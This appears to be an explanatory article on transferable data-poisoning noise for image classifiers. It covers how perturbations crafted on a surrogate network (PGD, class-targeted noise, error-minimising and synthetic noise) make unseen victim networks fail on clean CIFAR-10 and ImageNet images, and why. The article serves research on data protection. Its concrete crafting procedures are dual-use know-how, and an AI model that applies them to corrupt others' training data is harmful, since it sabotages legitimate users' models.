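# Transferable data-poisoning noise: how perturbations crafted on surrogate models make an unseen model fail on clean data

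## Background: the poisoner, the surrogate and the victim

Data poisoning means tampering with a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves badly. In one form, a poisoner adds faint noise to training images, and a neural network later trained on those images does poorly on unaltered ones. The poisoner seldom knows which network that will be, so they compute the noise on a model of their own, called the surrogate, and count on the harm transferring to the unknown network. The usual stated purpose is to let a photographer or a company publish pictures that people can look at but that nobody can usefully train on.

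### Fifty thousand pictures and a stranger

CIFAR-10, a standard collection for testing image classifiers, has 50,000 labelled training photographs in ten classes (cats, ships, lorries and so on) and a separate set of test photographs. Suppose an owner perturbs all 50,000 and puts them online with their correct labels. A stranger downloads them and trains a network of their choice from scratch. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, call the owner the poisoner and the stranger the victim; the victim's trained network is also commonly called the victim. In their setup, the poisoner does not know the network's architecture (how its layers fit together), its random starting weights or its training routine. The lower the network's accuracy on clean test images, the more successful the poisoning. ResNet-18, an 18-layer network common in these experiments,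 classifies about 94.6% of the test images correctly when trained on the clean set, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Papers use different names for the poisoner and the victim. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, call them the data owner and the unauthorised user. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, call the owner the defender and the unauthorised user the attacker, which reverses the usual security terms, where the poisoner is the attacker.

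A classifier is a function f with adjustable weights θ that takes an image x and returns a probability for each class. The loss L(f(x; θ), y) measures how badly those probabilities fit the true label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. For a picture of a cat, a network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over the training set. Each training step computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change as each weight increased, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. With θ fixed, one can also compute how fast the loss would change as each pixel grew brighter, and this pixel gradient is the poisoner's main tool.

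The noise has to stay small, so papers commonly cap the change to any colour value at ε = 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) follows earlier studies in treating this limit as imperceptible. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, so the owner of CIFAR-10 has about 154 million small changes to choose. Choosing them at random achieves little. In a comparison by Fowl and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on images with random noise still reached 90.5% accuracy. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning because the labels stay correct, unlike in dirty-label attacks, which also falsify the labels.

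The US standards agency NIST (2025) reserves "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of the training data, architecture and settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, though they may be able to query the model, and "grey-box" covers the range between. The owner of CIFAR-10 knows the training data exactly but nothing about the victim's network, so on a strict reading the owner is a grey-box attacker. Papers in this field nonetheless use "black-box" to mean that the network is unknown. The owner also cannot query the victim's model, because it does not yet exist when the owner publishes the data. Black-box attacks in this sense vary in difficulty, because a second ResNet-18 with fresh random weights is much more similar to a ResNet-18 surrogate than a network of another design would be.

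### Two problems, one inside the other

Write δᵢ for the noise on image i, and δ for all of it together. The owner wants to solve:

maximise over δ: E[ L(f(x; θ(δ)), y) ]

where θ(δ) = the θ that minimises Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

and no entry of any δᵢ exceeds ε in size.

Here E is the average over clean images that the victim has not trained on. In the second line, the victim trains to find weights that fit the perturbed pictures. In the first line, the owner chooses the noise that makes those weights give the largest possible loss on clean pictures. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, treat this two-level problem as the common aim of all such methods, though the methods approach it differently. In practice the owner cannot access the victim's test images, so the owner measures the clean loss on images already available.

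Evasion, the better-known attack on image classifiers, is a single-level optimisation problem. The attacker perturbs an input at test time to fool a trained model, maximising L(f(x + δ; θ), y) over δ with θ fixed. The target model's weights stay fixed even when the attacker cannot see that model and works from a surrogate. In poisoning, the weights depend on the noise, so changing δ changes the victim's θ. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) treat evasion and poisoning within one mathematical framework and attribute the extra difficulty of poisoning to having to track how the model changes as the training points change.

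The noise has to work in a training run that the data owner never sees. The victim starts from random weights, trains on the images in its own order, and may flip and crop them. The owner gets only one attempt, because Huang and colleagues assume, realistically, that nobody can change the noise once the images are released. The test images carry no noise, so any damage must be in the model's weights.

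The CIFAR-10 owner wants an availability attack, a kind of poisoning that lowers accuracy on clean images in general. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) call it indiscriminate poisoning in their survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify a few chosen inputs without changing its accuracy on other inputs. A backdoor ties a trigger, such as a small patch, to a class the attacker chooses, and the error appears only when the attacker also puts the trigger on a test image. Huang and colleagues point out that a backdoor is useless for data protection because the model still works well on clean data.

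### What can be solved, and where it stops

For simple models, the nested problem is manageable. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by as wide a margin as they can. They added one mislabelled image to a training set of 100 handwritten digits and shifted its pixels step by step in the direction that most raised the loss on separate validation images. In the runs they show, that one image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

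The calculation relies on convexity. A convex training loss has the shape of a bowl, and any point where its gradient is zero is a lowest point. Call the training loss on the poisoned data J and the loss on clean validation images V. A small change in δ moves the bottom of the bowl, but the gradient at the new bottom must again be zero, and that condition determines how the weights move. Differentiating it, and then applying the chain rule, gives

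dV/dδ = −(∂²J/∂δ∂θ) (∂²J/∂θ²)⁻¹ (∂V/∂θ),

provided the matrix in the middle has an inverse. The right-hand factor is the effect of the weights on the clean loss. The middle factor accounts for the curvature of the bowl, and the left-hand one for the effect of the noise on the training gradient. The poisoner moves δ a little in the direction of this result, retrains, and repeats. Only the inner problem has an exact solution, though. The outer one is non-convex even for a support vector machine, and Biggio and colleagues claim good local maxima for their method, not the worst poison possible.

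*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) explains why this derivation does not carry over to deep networks. A deep network's loss is not bowl-shaped, and training usually stops before the gradient is very close to zero, so the derivation's starting assumption fails. The curvature matrix is also too large to use. It has a row and a column for every weight, so the memory it needs grows with the square of the number of weights, and the time to invert it grows with the cube. Even the small digit-recognition network in the paper's experiments has more than 450,000 weights, so its curvature matrix would have about 200 billion entries.

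One could instead treat the whole training run, from the starting weights to the last update, as one long formula and differentiate through it. In its plain form, this requires keeping every intermediate set of weights in memory. It also takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues train their test networks for 100 passes over the data, which would be about 39,000 updates on 50,000 images with batches of 128. Differentiating through all of them yields one step on δ, and the next step requires a new training run. Fowl and colleagues call the direct solution intractable for neural networks for these reasons.

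Muñoz-González and colleagues reduced the memory required by running gradient descent backwards, recomputing the earlier weights from the later ones, and by cutting the inner training short. Adding ten of their poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones raised the digit network's error only slightly, while it raised the error of logistic regression, a linear classifier, from 2% to 4.3%. Because only about 1% of the training images were poisoned, the result is weak evidence about what happens when someone perturbs the whole set.

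Researchers began using surrogates in poisoning because of these difficulties. Biggio and colleagues had already noted that an attacker without the real training data could use a substitute set from the same distribution. Muñoz-González and colleagues added the surrogate learner, which stands in for a model that is unknown or too hard to attack directly, and ran what they believed to be the first systematic test of whether poison transfers. On spam and malware data, points computed on one linear classifier hurt another linear classifier about as much as the first, and hurt a small neural network less. Points computed on the neural network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. Poison had little or no useful effect when transferred in either direction between logistic regression and the digit network.

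### Unlearnable data

Poisoning methods changed after 2017 largely in how many training points they altered and by how much. Earlier poisoners altered or inserted a few points, often heavily and with false labels, while the newer methods change every image imperceptibly.

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, trained one network to generate the noise and paired it with a small convolutional network they called an imaginary victim. The imaginary victim took training steps on the perturbed images, and the generator adjusted its noise to make the resulting weights perform worse on clean ones. With a budget of 0.032, or about 8/255, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77% to 29%. The noise also did serious damage to VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models, standard types of image network that had not been used to make it. The method was slow, taking five to seven days on a graphics processor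 for simple datasets, according to Fowl and colleagues.

Cinà and colleagues object that control over most of a training set is a very demanding assumption, since the usual worry is about data gathered from many sources. They are surely right about an outside saboteur, but the assumption is much more natural for the data's owner. Feng and colleagues already had owners in mind, such as an organisation that might agree to release internal data for peer assessment without wanting the recipient to build a good model from it. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, considered social media companies, which publish users' images while training their own models on them. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses the example of a company that publishes dash-cam footage. Approved laboratories receive a key and can remove the noise,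 while everyone else gets frames on which standard models fail. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues stress that owners cannot recall data once they publish it, so the noise has to withstand methods that people invent later.

The phrase "unlearnable examples" comes from Huang and colleagues, who used error-minimising noise. This noise pushes the training loss on an image towards zero, leaving almost no error for training to correct. They alternated between training a ResNet-18 surrogate and adjusting the noise, both to lower the same loss. After training on the poisoned images, a fresh ResNet-18 scored 19.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images, a DenseNet-121 scored 20.3% and a VGG-11 scored 29.0%. All three exceed 91% when trained on clean data.

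Error-maximising noise instead raises a trained surrogate's loss on the true label, as an evasion attack does. A picture of a cat, for example, typically gains patterns that the surrogate associates with another class. Synthetic noise needs no surrogate because its maker draws patterns from a fixed recipe, such as one pattern per class. Yuan and Wu (2021) replaced the surrogate network with a kernel, a formula that approximates how very wide networks train.

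Early results on error-maximising noise conflicted. In January 2021 Huang and colleagues reported that networks still learned from the images when the noise was computed separately for each one. In June Fowl and colleagues reported that error-maximising noise in the form of ordinary adversarial examples, made on one fixed surrogate, poisoned a ResNet-18 more severely than any of the purpose-built methods in their comparison.

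## Crafting error-maximising noise on one surrogate

Fowl and colleagues' method, which they call adversarial poisoning, uses the standard procedure for evasion attacks. The owner trains a surrogate on the clean images and freezes its weights. Then, without using the victim model, the owner computes noise for each training image that makes the surrogate misclassify it, and publishes the noisy image under its true label.

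### The procedure

For CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 surrogate for 40 epochs, or passes over the data. Call its final weights θ*. For an image x with label y, the owner then repeats one update many times:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε).

Here g is the gradient of the surrogate's loss L(f(x + δ; θ*), y) with respect to the pixels, and α is a small step size. The procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although in this case it increases the loss.

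The sign function comes from the cap on each pixel. A small change d in the image changes the loss by about Σⱼ gⱼdⱼ, summed over the 3,072 colour values. If no value may move by more than α, this sum is largest when every value moves by the full α in the direction of its own gradient. The sum is then α Σⱼ|gⱼ|, which can be large even if each term is tiny, because there are thousands of terms.

Clipping keeps the noise within budget, so with ε at 8/255, a colour value of 120 must end up between 112 and 128. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) independently tested a very similar attack with 100 steps of size ε/5. A value can reach its limit in five of these steps, but the later ones still matter because the gradient at one pixel shifts as the other pixels change, so some values have to move back.

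Fowl and colleagues took 250 steps. At each step they also applied random transformations of the kind used in training, so that the noise would still work after the victim flipped or cropped the image. They chose transformations that let the gradient be traced back to the pixels. The transformations made little difference in an earlier workshop paper, *Adversarial Examples Make Stronger Poisons* (2021), in which Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues tested a variant of the update rule. A ResNet-18 victim scored 6.17% with them and 6.96% without.

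The procedure resembles adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images so that it resists evasion attacks. In adversarial training, however, the trainer keeps recomputing the noise against the current network. The owner's noise is fixed once the images are published, so the victim has to fit only one version of each picture.

### Untargeted and class-targeted noise

The update above is untargeted. Over the whole training set, it tries to solve

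maximise over δ: Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), yᵢ),

with every entry of δᵢ between −ε and ε. Any wrong answer will do, so one cat may drift towards "dog" and the next towards "frog".

The class-targeted version fixes the wrong answer in advance:

minimise over δ: Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), h(yᵢ)).

Here h is a permutation that maps every class to a different one. Fowl and colleagues shifted each label three places down the class list, wrapping round at the end. On CIFAR-10, the target label is therefore "frog" for cat images, "lorry" for frog images and "bird" for lorry images.

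The second formula contains a minimum, so Liu and colleagues describe the method as minimising a loss with target labels. The noise is still error-maximising because the target label is wrong. The surrogate's probabilities add up to one, so noise that pushes the probability of "frog" towards 1 pushes that of the true label, "cat", towards 0 and raises the loss on "cat".

Tao and colleagues compared error-maximising and error-minimising noise on the same frozen surrogate, a VGG-16 trained on clean CIFAR-10. The error-maximising noise, which pushed each class towards a fixed wrong class, cut a ResNet-18 victim's accuracy from 94.62% to 15.70% at 8/255. The error-minimising noise, which pushed each image further towards its own class, left accuracy at 61.35%. Huang and colleagues got much lower accuracy from error-minimising noise, but they kept training the surrogate while they adjusted the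 noise.

### From two levels to one

Adversarial poisoning replaces θ(δ), the weights the victim would learn from the poisoned images, with the constant θ*. The noise on one image then has no effect on the loss of any other, so the owner can solve the sum as 50,000 separate problems. Each step on an image takes one gradient through the network, so 250 steps on every image take roughly as much computation as 250 epochs of ordinary training.

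Tao and colleagues reported that their targeted attack took 38.5 minutes on CIFAR-10, including 25.9 minutes to train the surrogate. The method of Feng and colleagues, which uses an imaginary victim, took 7,412 minutes. A ResNet-18 scored 15.70% after the first attack and 15.76% after the second.

The one-level problem serves the owner's goal only indirectly, because it raises the surrogate's loss on perturbed images rather than the victim's loss on clean ones. The owner can train a few test victims to see whether the poison works, but the noise calculation doesn't use the results. It also ignores that the victim learns from all the images together.

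Noise crafted to attack a surrogate does not always make the victim fail. In the workshop paper, Fowl and colleagues made noise with several other evasion attacks at the same 8/255 budget and trained ResNet-18 victims on each set. With noise from a single large gradient step, the victim reached 76.35% accuracy on clean data. An attack that raises the score of the runner-up class reduced accuracy to 48.40%, but one that inflates the surrogate's internal features left it at 83.26%. The kind of surrogate also matters. When the noise came from a robust surrogate, one trained to resist faint noise, the victim still reached 81.79%.

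### How far accuracy fell on CIFAR-10

Fowl and colleagues crafted the noise with 250 steps of untargeted PGD on an ordinary ResNet-18 surrogate, and it lowered clean test accuracy for all five architectures they tried. The figures are the percentages of clean test images that a newly trained victim model classified correctly.

| Victim | Clean training data | Noise at 4/255 | Noise at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
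| ResNet-18 | 94.56 | 40.14 | 6.25 |
| VGG-19 | 92.24 | 52.97 | 10.98 |
| GoogLeNet | 94.68 | 41.06 | 7.03 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.90 | 42.91 | 7.16 |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.31 | 33.99 | 6.11 |

At 8/255, four of the five victims scored below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing, so they had learned something systematically wrong. The poison was much weaker at 4/255, where the ResNet-18 still classified two in five clean images correctly.

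The 8/255 column probably overstates the method's effect. Fowl and colleagues acknowledge that untargeted noise gives unstable results, and that their untargeted figures come from one of their better poisoned datasets. Their class-targeted noise lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy to 7.25%. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) reports 8.15% for class-targeted noise regenerated with the published code. (It describes the 6.25% result as targeted, although Fowl and colleagues list it as untargeted.) *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) reports a later re-test, with accuracies between 11.2% and 11.8% for ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 victims, and 24.21% for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The method therefore seems to reliably reduce standard convolutional networks to near-chance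 accuracy, but not to well below chance.

The choice of surrogate also affected the results, and matching the victim's architecture did not always produce the strongest noise. In the workshop paper's tests, noise from a VGG-19 surrogate reduced VGG-19 victims to 20.88% accuracy, while noise from a ResNet-18 reduced them to 10.98%. Of the five surrogates tested, the ResNet-18 produced the strongest noise against every victim. The deeper ResNet-50 came second against three of the five victims, and a plain convolutional network came second against the other two.

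Fowl and colleagues also compared their poison with earlier methods, all on ResNet-18 victims with noise limited to 8/255. Random noise, the control, left the victims with 90.52% accuracy on clean data. TensorClog, which is designed to make the training gradients vanish, reduced accuracy to 84.24%. Gradient alignment, which chooses noise so that training on it pushes the weights in a harmful direction, reduced it to 36.83%, and the error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues reduced it to 19.93%.

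That control shows less than it may seem to, because its random noise differed from image to image. Tao and colleagues drew one random pattern per class, added it to every image of that class, and reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.12% without a surrogate, lower than with their own targeted adversarial noise. In a separate test, which limited the overall size of the noise instead of the change at each pixel, the random patterns failed against DenseNet-121, while the surrogate-based attacks still worked. A surrogate is therefore not strictly necessary for strong poison, but it supplies noise that varies from image to image and still does harm.

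### ImageNet

Whether the noise had a fixed target hardly mattered on CIFAR-10 but mattered a great deal on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. With noise limited to 8/255, Fowl and colleagues found that the victim's accuracy on ImageNet was 36.63% with untargeted noise and 1.45% with class-targeted noise, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

They attribute the gap to how concentrated the surrogate's errors are. Class-targeted noise that works makes the surrogate assign nearly all images of a class to the same wrong class, because every image acquires patterns of that wrong class. The victim's training data then contains one consistent false association per label. Untargeted noise can spread the images of one class over many wrong classes. A ten-class dataset has only nine wrong classes for each image, but a 1,000-class dataset has 999, and patterns of any one wrong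 class may appear under many different labels.

The explanation fits both datasets. It may also account for the instability of untargeted noise on CIFAR-10, since the wrong classes that images drift towards depend on the surrogate. For an owner with many classes, the fixed target is the practical choice, and it takes no extra computation. Fowl and colleagues also released ImageNet-P, a poisoned copy of ImageNet, so that others could test how well the protection holds.

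### Twenty steps and 250

Huang and colleagues also used a trained ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255, but they took only 20 PGD steps. They found error-maximising noise too weak when they computed it separately for each image. Using one pattern per class did stop the network from learning later in training, but by then it had already reached about 50% accuracy on clean images, which someone could keep by stopping early. They called error-maximising noise only partially effective and turned to error-minimising noise.

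The number of crafting steps accounts for much of the disagreement. In the workshop paper, a ResNet-18 victim's accuracy was 16.53% after 50 steps, 9.87% after 100 and 6.25% after 250. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that class-targeted noise left accuracy at 61.84% after ten steps and 11.59% after 100. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore comes well before step 250.

Noise crafted in too few steps causes few errors. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested their poisoned images on a second ResNet-18, trained separately on clean data. It misclassified only 14% of the images crafted in ten steps, compared with 96% of those crafted in 250 steps.

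The number of steps is only a rough measure of how well the owner has solved the problem, though. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tested a version of the attack with momentum, in which each step keeps part of the direction of earlier ones. Ten of these steps cut the victim's accuracy to 25.27%, far below the 61.84% from ten plain steps. With 250 momentum steps it fell to 12.36%, a worse result for the owner than 250 plain steps gave. All these figures are accuracies at the end of training, and more steps did not reliably lower the best accuracy a victim reached during training.

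### Protecting a few faces

In the cases so far, the owner perturbed the entire training set, but a person who posts portraits controls only a small part of what a face-recognition company collects. Huang and colleagues tested the second case on WebFace, a collection of face photographs. They added noise to the photographs of 50 people, left those of the other 10,525 clean, and trained a recognition network on both groups. On clean test photographs, the network identified the 50 protected people 16% of the time and everyone else 86% of the time.

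Fowl and colleagues ran the same kind of test with adversarial poisoning, and accuracy on the protected people fell from 86% to 8%, half the accuracy left by error-minimising noise. The poison only has to stop the network from linking 50 names to 50 real faces, rather than ruin the whole network, and each of those names appears in training only with perturbed pictures. The result is much weaker evidence of protection for people whose clean photographs are also in circulation.

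The method also needs a surrogate trained on clean data, which Fowl and colleagues list as a limitation. A company with a complete labelled collection can train one before it publishes anything. A single person cannot train a useful face classifier on their own portraits alone, because the classifier must learn to distinguish them from other people. Huang and colleagues addressed the same problem by assuming that the user has a small set of other faces, for which they used 100 people from a second public collection, CelebA. The owner can reuse a trained surrogate for new pictures, since the noise on one image does not depend on the noise on any other.

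## Why a model that fits the noise fails on clean images

A poisoned picture of a dog still looks like a dog and has the correct label, but training on such pictures can make a model fail on clean images. Fowl and colleagues offer an explanation. The noise that makes the surrogate classify the picture as a cat contains patterns that neural networks use to recognise cats, although people cannot see them. The victim is trained on these patterns under the label "dog", so it learns to treat them as a sign of a dog, as if pictures of cats had been mislabelled. Clean photographs of cats contain the same patterns, so the victim labels those photographs "dog" as well.

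### Features that faint noise can reverse

The explanation builds on earlier work about evasion attacks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that such attacks succeed because image collections contain patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny change can reverse. They call these patterns non-robust features. A feature, in their sense, is any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

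E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

so that f tends to be higher for one class than for the other. It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small adversarial change to the image can make it misleading. Ordinary training lowers the loss with whatever features are useful, so it doesn't favor pointed ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

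To show that networks can classify with non-robust features alone, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a trained network assigned it to a chosen target class, then relabeled it as that class. To a person, nearly every new label looks wrong. A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of clean test images correctly when the targets were random and 43.7% when each class had a fixed target, compared with 95.3% for training on the original images. The 43.7% is more surprising because, with fixed targets, the visible content of the images is consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would have got almost every test image wrong.

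Separately trained networks tend to learn similar non-robust features, which would explain why noise made on one network can mislead another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often evasion attacks made on the ResNet-50 also fooled ordinary networks of that architecture.

Three months later, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, pointed out that the relabelling experiment already implied a poisoning attack. Suppose every image of class k has noise that pushes it towards class k + 1, and also has the label k + 1. A network trained on these images often classifies clean images correctly. Subtracting one from every label gives the noisy images their correct labels back, and training runs exactly as before because class numbers are only names. But the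 network's answers also move down by one, so it often labels clean cats "bird" and clean dogs "deer", the classes just before them in the CIFAR-10 list. Nakkiran concluded from the 43.7% result that imperceptible changes to the training images could make a network give these shifted answers at the same rate. The class-targeted poison of 2021 is the same attack with a shift of three places and a larger noise budget.

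### Tests on poisoned networks

Unlike error-minimising noise, adversarial poisoning lets the victims train well. Fowl and colleagues found that all five victim architectures classified at least 99.9% of the poisoned training images correctly. On the clean versions of those images, the ResNet-18's accuracy dropped from 99.99% to 6.16%, about the same as its 6.25% on the test set, and the VGG-19's dropped from 99.95% to 10.98%.

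The victim had fitted a noisy copy of every one of these pictures, so its failure is not due to unfamiliarity. Removing the noise changes no colour value by more than 8/255, but that is enough to make the victim misclassify them. Fowl and colleagues describe the clean training images as adversarial examples for the poisoned network. A mismatch between noisy and clean images alone would not explain the failure, because random noise of the same size did little harm in their tests.

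With class-targeted noise, the explanation predicts which mistakes the victim will make. Because the noise pushed cats towards "frog", frogs towards "lorry" and lorries towards "bird", the victim should label clean frogs "cat", clean lorries "frog" and clean birds "lorry". Fowl and colleagues compared the surrogate's answers on the perturbed images with the victim's answers on clean test images, and found that the two separately trained networks confused the same pairs of classes.

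Consistent confusion also explains how accuracy can fall below chance. On 10,000 test images, a random guesser's score would typically differ from 10% by only about 0.3 percentage points, so a network that scores 6.25% must be using information about the true class. Liu and colleagues therefore prefer to judge protection by how close the victim model comes to random guessing. They note that a lower score can mean the model has learned to tell the classes apart but labels them incorrectly.

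To reverse the supposed mislabelling, Fowl and colleagues also kept the poisoned images but replaced the correct labels with the surrogate's wrong answers. A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs scored 75.69% on clean test images, up from 6.25%, when each label was the surrogate's full list of probabilities, and 78.98% when it was the surrogate's top answer. The victim cannot use this as a defence because relabelling requires the surrogate, and training a surrogate requires clean data.

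However, the surrogate's labels might also have helped by showing where it draws the boundaries between classes, which a new network could copy even if the noise held no useful features. To test this, Fowl and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 surrogate to label photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, then trained new networks on them. The ResNet-18 scored 30.19% on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the best of the five architectures scored 40.71%. Copying may therefore explain some of the gain from relabelling, but not most of it. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* raised a similar objection to the work of Ilyas and colleagues. They replied that the new network cannot be copying weights, because their results hold across architectures, and that copying useful features is what they claim happens.

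In a further experiment, Fowl and colleagues removed every picture of a cat from the relabelled, class-targeted images and trained a network on the rest. The only evidence of cats left was in the noise on aeroplanes, the class that the three-place shift moves to "cat". The network still recognised clean cats, but it failed on clean frogs, which it tended to label "lorry". The cat pictures had been the only ones with frog noise, and the frog pictures had lorry noise and the label "lorry". So the network had also learned what frogs look like, and relied on that when no training picture had frog noise. The visible content of a poisoned picture does affect training, even though the noise usually outweighs it.

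### A worked illustration

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how a model can fit poisoned data almost perfectly and still do worse than guessing on clean data.

Each data point has 101 coordinates and belongs to class +1 or −1 with equal probability. For class +1, the first coordinate averages 1 and the other hundred average 0.1 each. For class −1, these averages are −1 and −0.1. Each coordinate varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 1. The first coordinate represents a visible feature, and the hundred weak ones represent non-robust features.

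The model has one weight per coordinate and predicts class +1 when the weighted sum w · x is positive. Training sets w to the average of the training points in class +1. This is the best possible rule here, because the two classes are mirror images and every coordinate varies equally. If the test points of class +1 have average m, then

accuracy = Φ( w · m / |w| ),

where |w| is the length of w and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

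On clean data, w and m are both (1, 0.1, …, 0.1). Then w · m = 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2 and |w| = √2, so accuracy is Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.41), or about 92%. Using the first coordinate alone would give 84%.

The owner now uses this clean-trained model as the surrogate, with a budget of 0.3 per coordinate. All its weights are positive, so the noise that raises the loss most subtracts 0.3 from every coordinate of a class +1 point and adds 0.3 to every coordinate of a class −1 point. The average of class +1 becomes (0.7, −0.2, …, −0.2). The strong coordinate still has the correct sign, but all hundred weak ones have changed sign.

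The victim's weights equal this new average. On the poisoned data, w · m = 0.49 + 100 × 0.04 = 4.49 and |w| = 2.12, so accuracy is Φ(2.12), or about 98%. On clean data, w · m = 0.7 − 100 × 0.2 × 0.1 = −1.3, so accuracy is Φ(−0.61), or about 27%.

| Model | Accuracy on clean points | Accuracy on poisoned points |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean points | 92% | 18% |
| Trained on poisoned points | 27% | 98% |

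Both low figures come from the same product, −1.3. In this simple setting, noise that makes the surrogate fail on poisoned points must also make the victim fail on clean ones. This is not guaranteed for deep networks, where some evasion attacks have failed when used as poisons.

Clean accuracy also depends on the size of the shift. At a shift of 0.1, the weak coordinates average zero and the victim relies on the strong one, which still gives 84% accuracy. Accuracy falls below 50% only when the shift exceeds about 0.18, because the noise has to reverse the weak coordinates enough for them to outweigh the strong one.

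### The shortcut account

In the illustration, the poisoned data were easier to fit than the clean data, at 98% against 92%. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) offers a rival explanation based on this ease. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in training but not in real use, such as grass in a collection where every cow stands in a field. On this account, the noise only has to predict the label so easily that the victim relies on it and neglects the picture, whether or not the noise resembles a real class. Clean test images lack the noise, so the victim has little basis for classifying them.

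Yu and colleagues tested how easily the noise can be classified. They separated it from the images, gave each piece of noise its image's label, and fitted a linear classifier, which adds up pixel values with a fixed weight for each pixel and class. The classifier reached 49.9% training accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. On the noise alone, it reached 91.5% for untargeted adversarial noise and 100% for class-targeted adversarial noise, error-minimising noise and noise from two other methods. Noise that a linear classifier can sort perfectly is called linearly separable. Changing the type of activation function in the surrogates, a possible cause of the effect, made little difference.

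They then made separable noise without a surrogate. They drew random points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, one corner per class, and turned the points into faint image patterns. They report that this noise was as powerful as the optimised kinds and took seconds to make for ImageNet, while the optimised kinds took dozens of hours. Liu and colleagues found broadly similar results when they re-tested the noise on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 scored 23.92% after training with the synthetic noise, 24.82% with error-minimising noise and 19.11% with class-targeted adversarial noise.

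Linearly separable noise can therefore be enough to poison a network, but noise can also work without being linearly separable. In their 2023 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested autoregressive noise, in which a fixed rule relating neighbouring pixels generates each class's patterns. A linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of this noise, less than it could fit of the clean images. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images scored just 13.77% on clean ones. A two-layer convolutional network can separate autoregressive noise, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that "simple" describes effective noise better than "linearly separable".

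The victim model never trains on the noise alone, only on images with the noise added. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore also fitted linear classifiers to the poisoned images.

| CIFAR-10 training set | ResNet-18 on clean test images | Linear fit to the noise alone | Linear fit to the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37% | – | 53.94% |
| Class-targeted adversarial noise | 7.96% | 100% | 62.40% |
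| Error-minimising noise, one per image | 24.56% | 100% | 100% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 25.75% | 100% | 100% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.77% | 39.58% | 53.97% |

Error-minimising and synthetic noise create a linear shortcut that remains after the noise is added to the images, but adversarial noise mostly does not. A linear classifier does only slightly better on adversarially poisoned images than on clean ones, and orthogonal projection, a defence that removes the linearly predictable part of the data, barely helps against them. The victim, a deep network, still fits these images almost perfectly, so it must rely on something more complicated than a linear rule.

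The two accounts also predict different mistakes. If the noise were only an easy code for the label, the victim model should classify clean images more or less arbitrarily, with accuracy near 10% and no particular tendency to mistake frogs for cats. The matching confusions and the success of relabelling therefore favour the mislabelled-feature account for error-maximising noise. The shortcut account fits error-minimising and synthetic noise better. A poison can involve both mechanisms, because non-robust features that always appear under the same wrong label are also easy to learn.

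### Noise from a linear classifier

If easy patterns are enough, a poisoner may not need a deep surrogate. In 2026 Liu and colleagues tested this with a method they call perturbation-induced linearisation. They train a linear classifier on the clean images, then optimise the noise δ so that this classifier predicts the true class from δ alone but gives every class about the same probability on the altered image x − δ. The owner publishes x − δ.

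On CIFAR-10, the whole procedure took about 40 seconds, while adversarial poisoning took over 11 hours in the same comparison. With the usual 8/255 budget, the noise reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 92.11% to 12.77%, and that of four other architectures to between 14% and 21%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 66% to 2.26%, close to the 1% expected from guessing.

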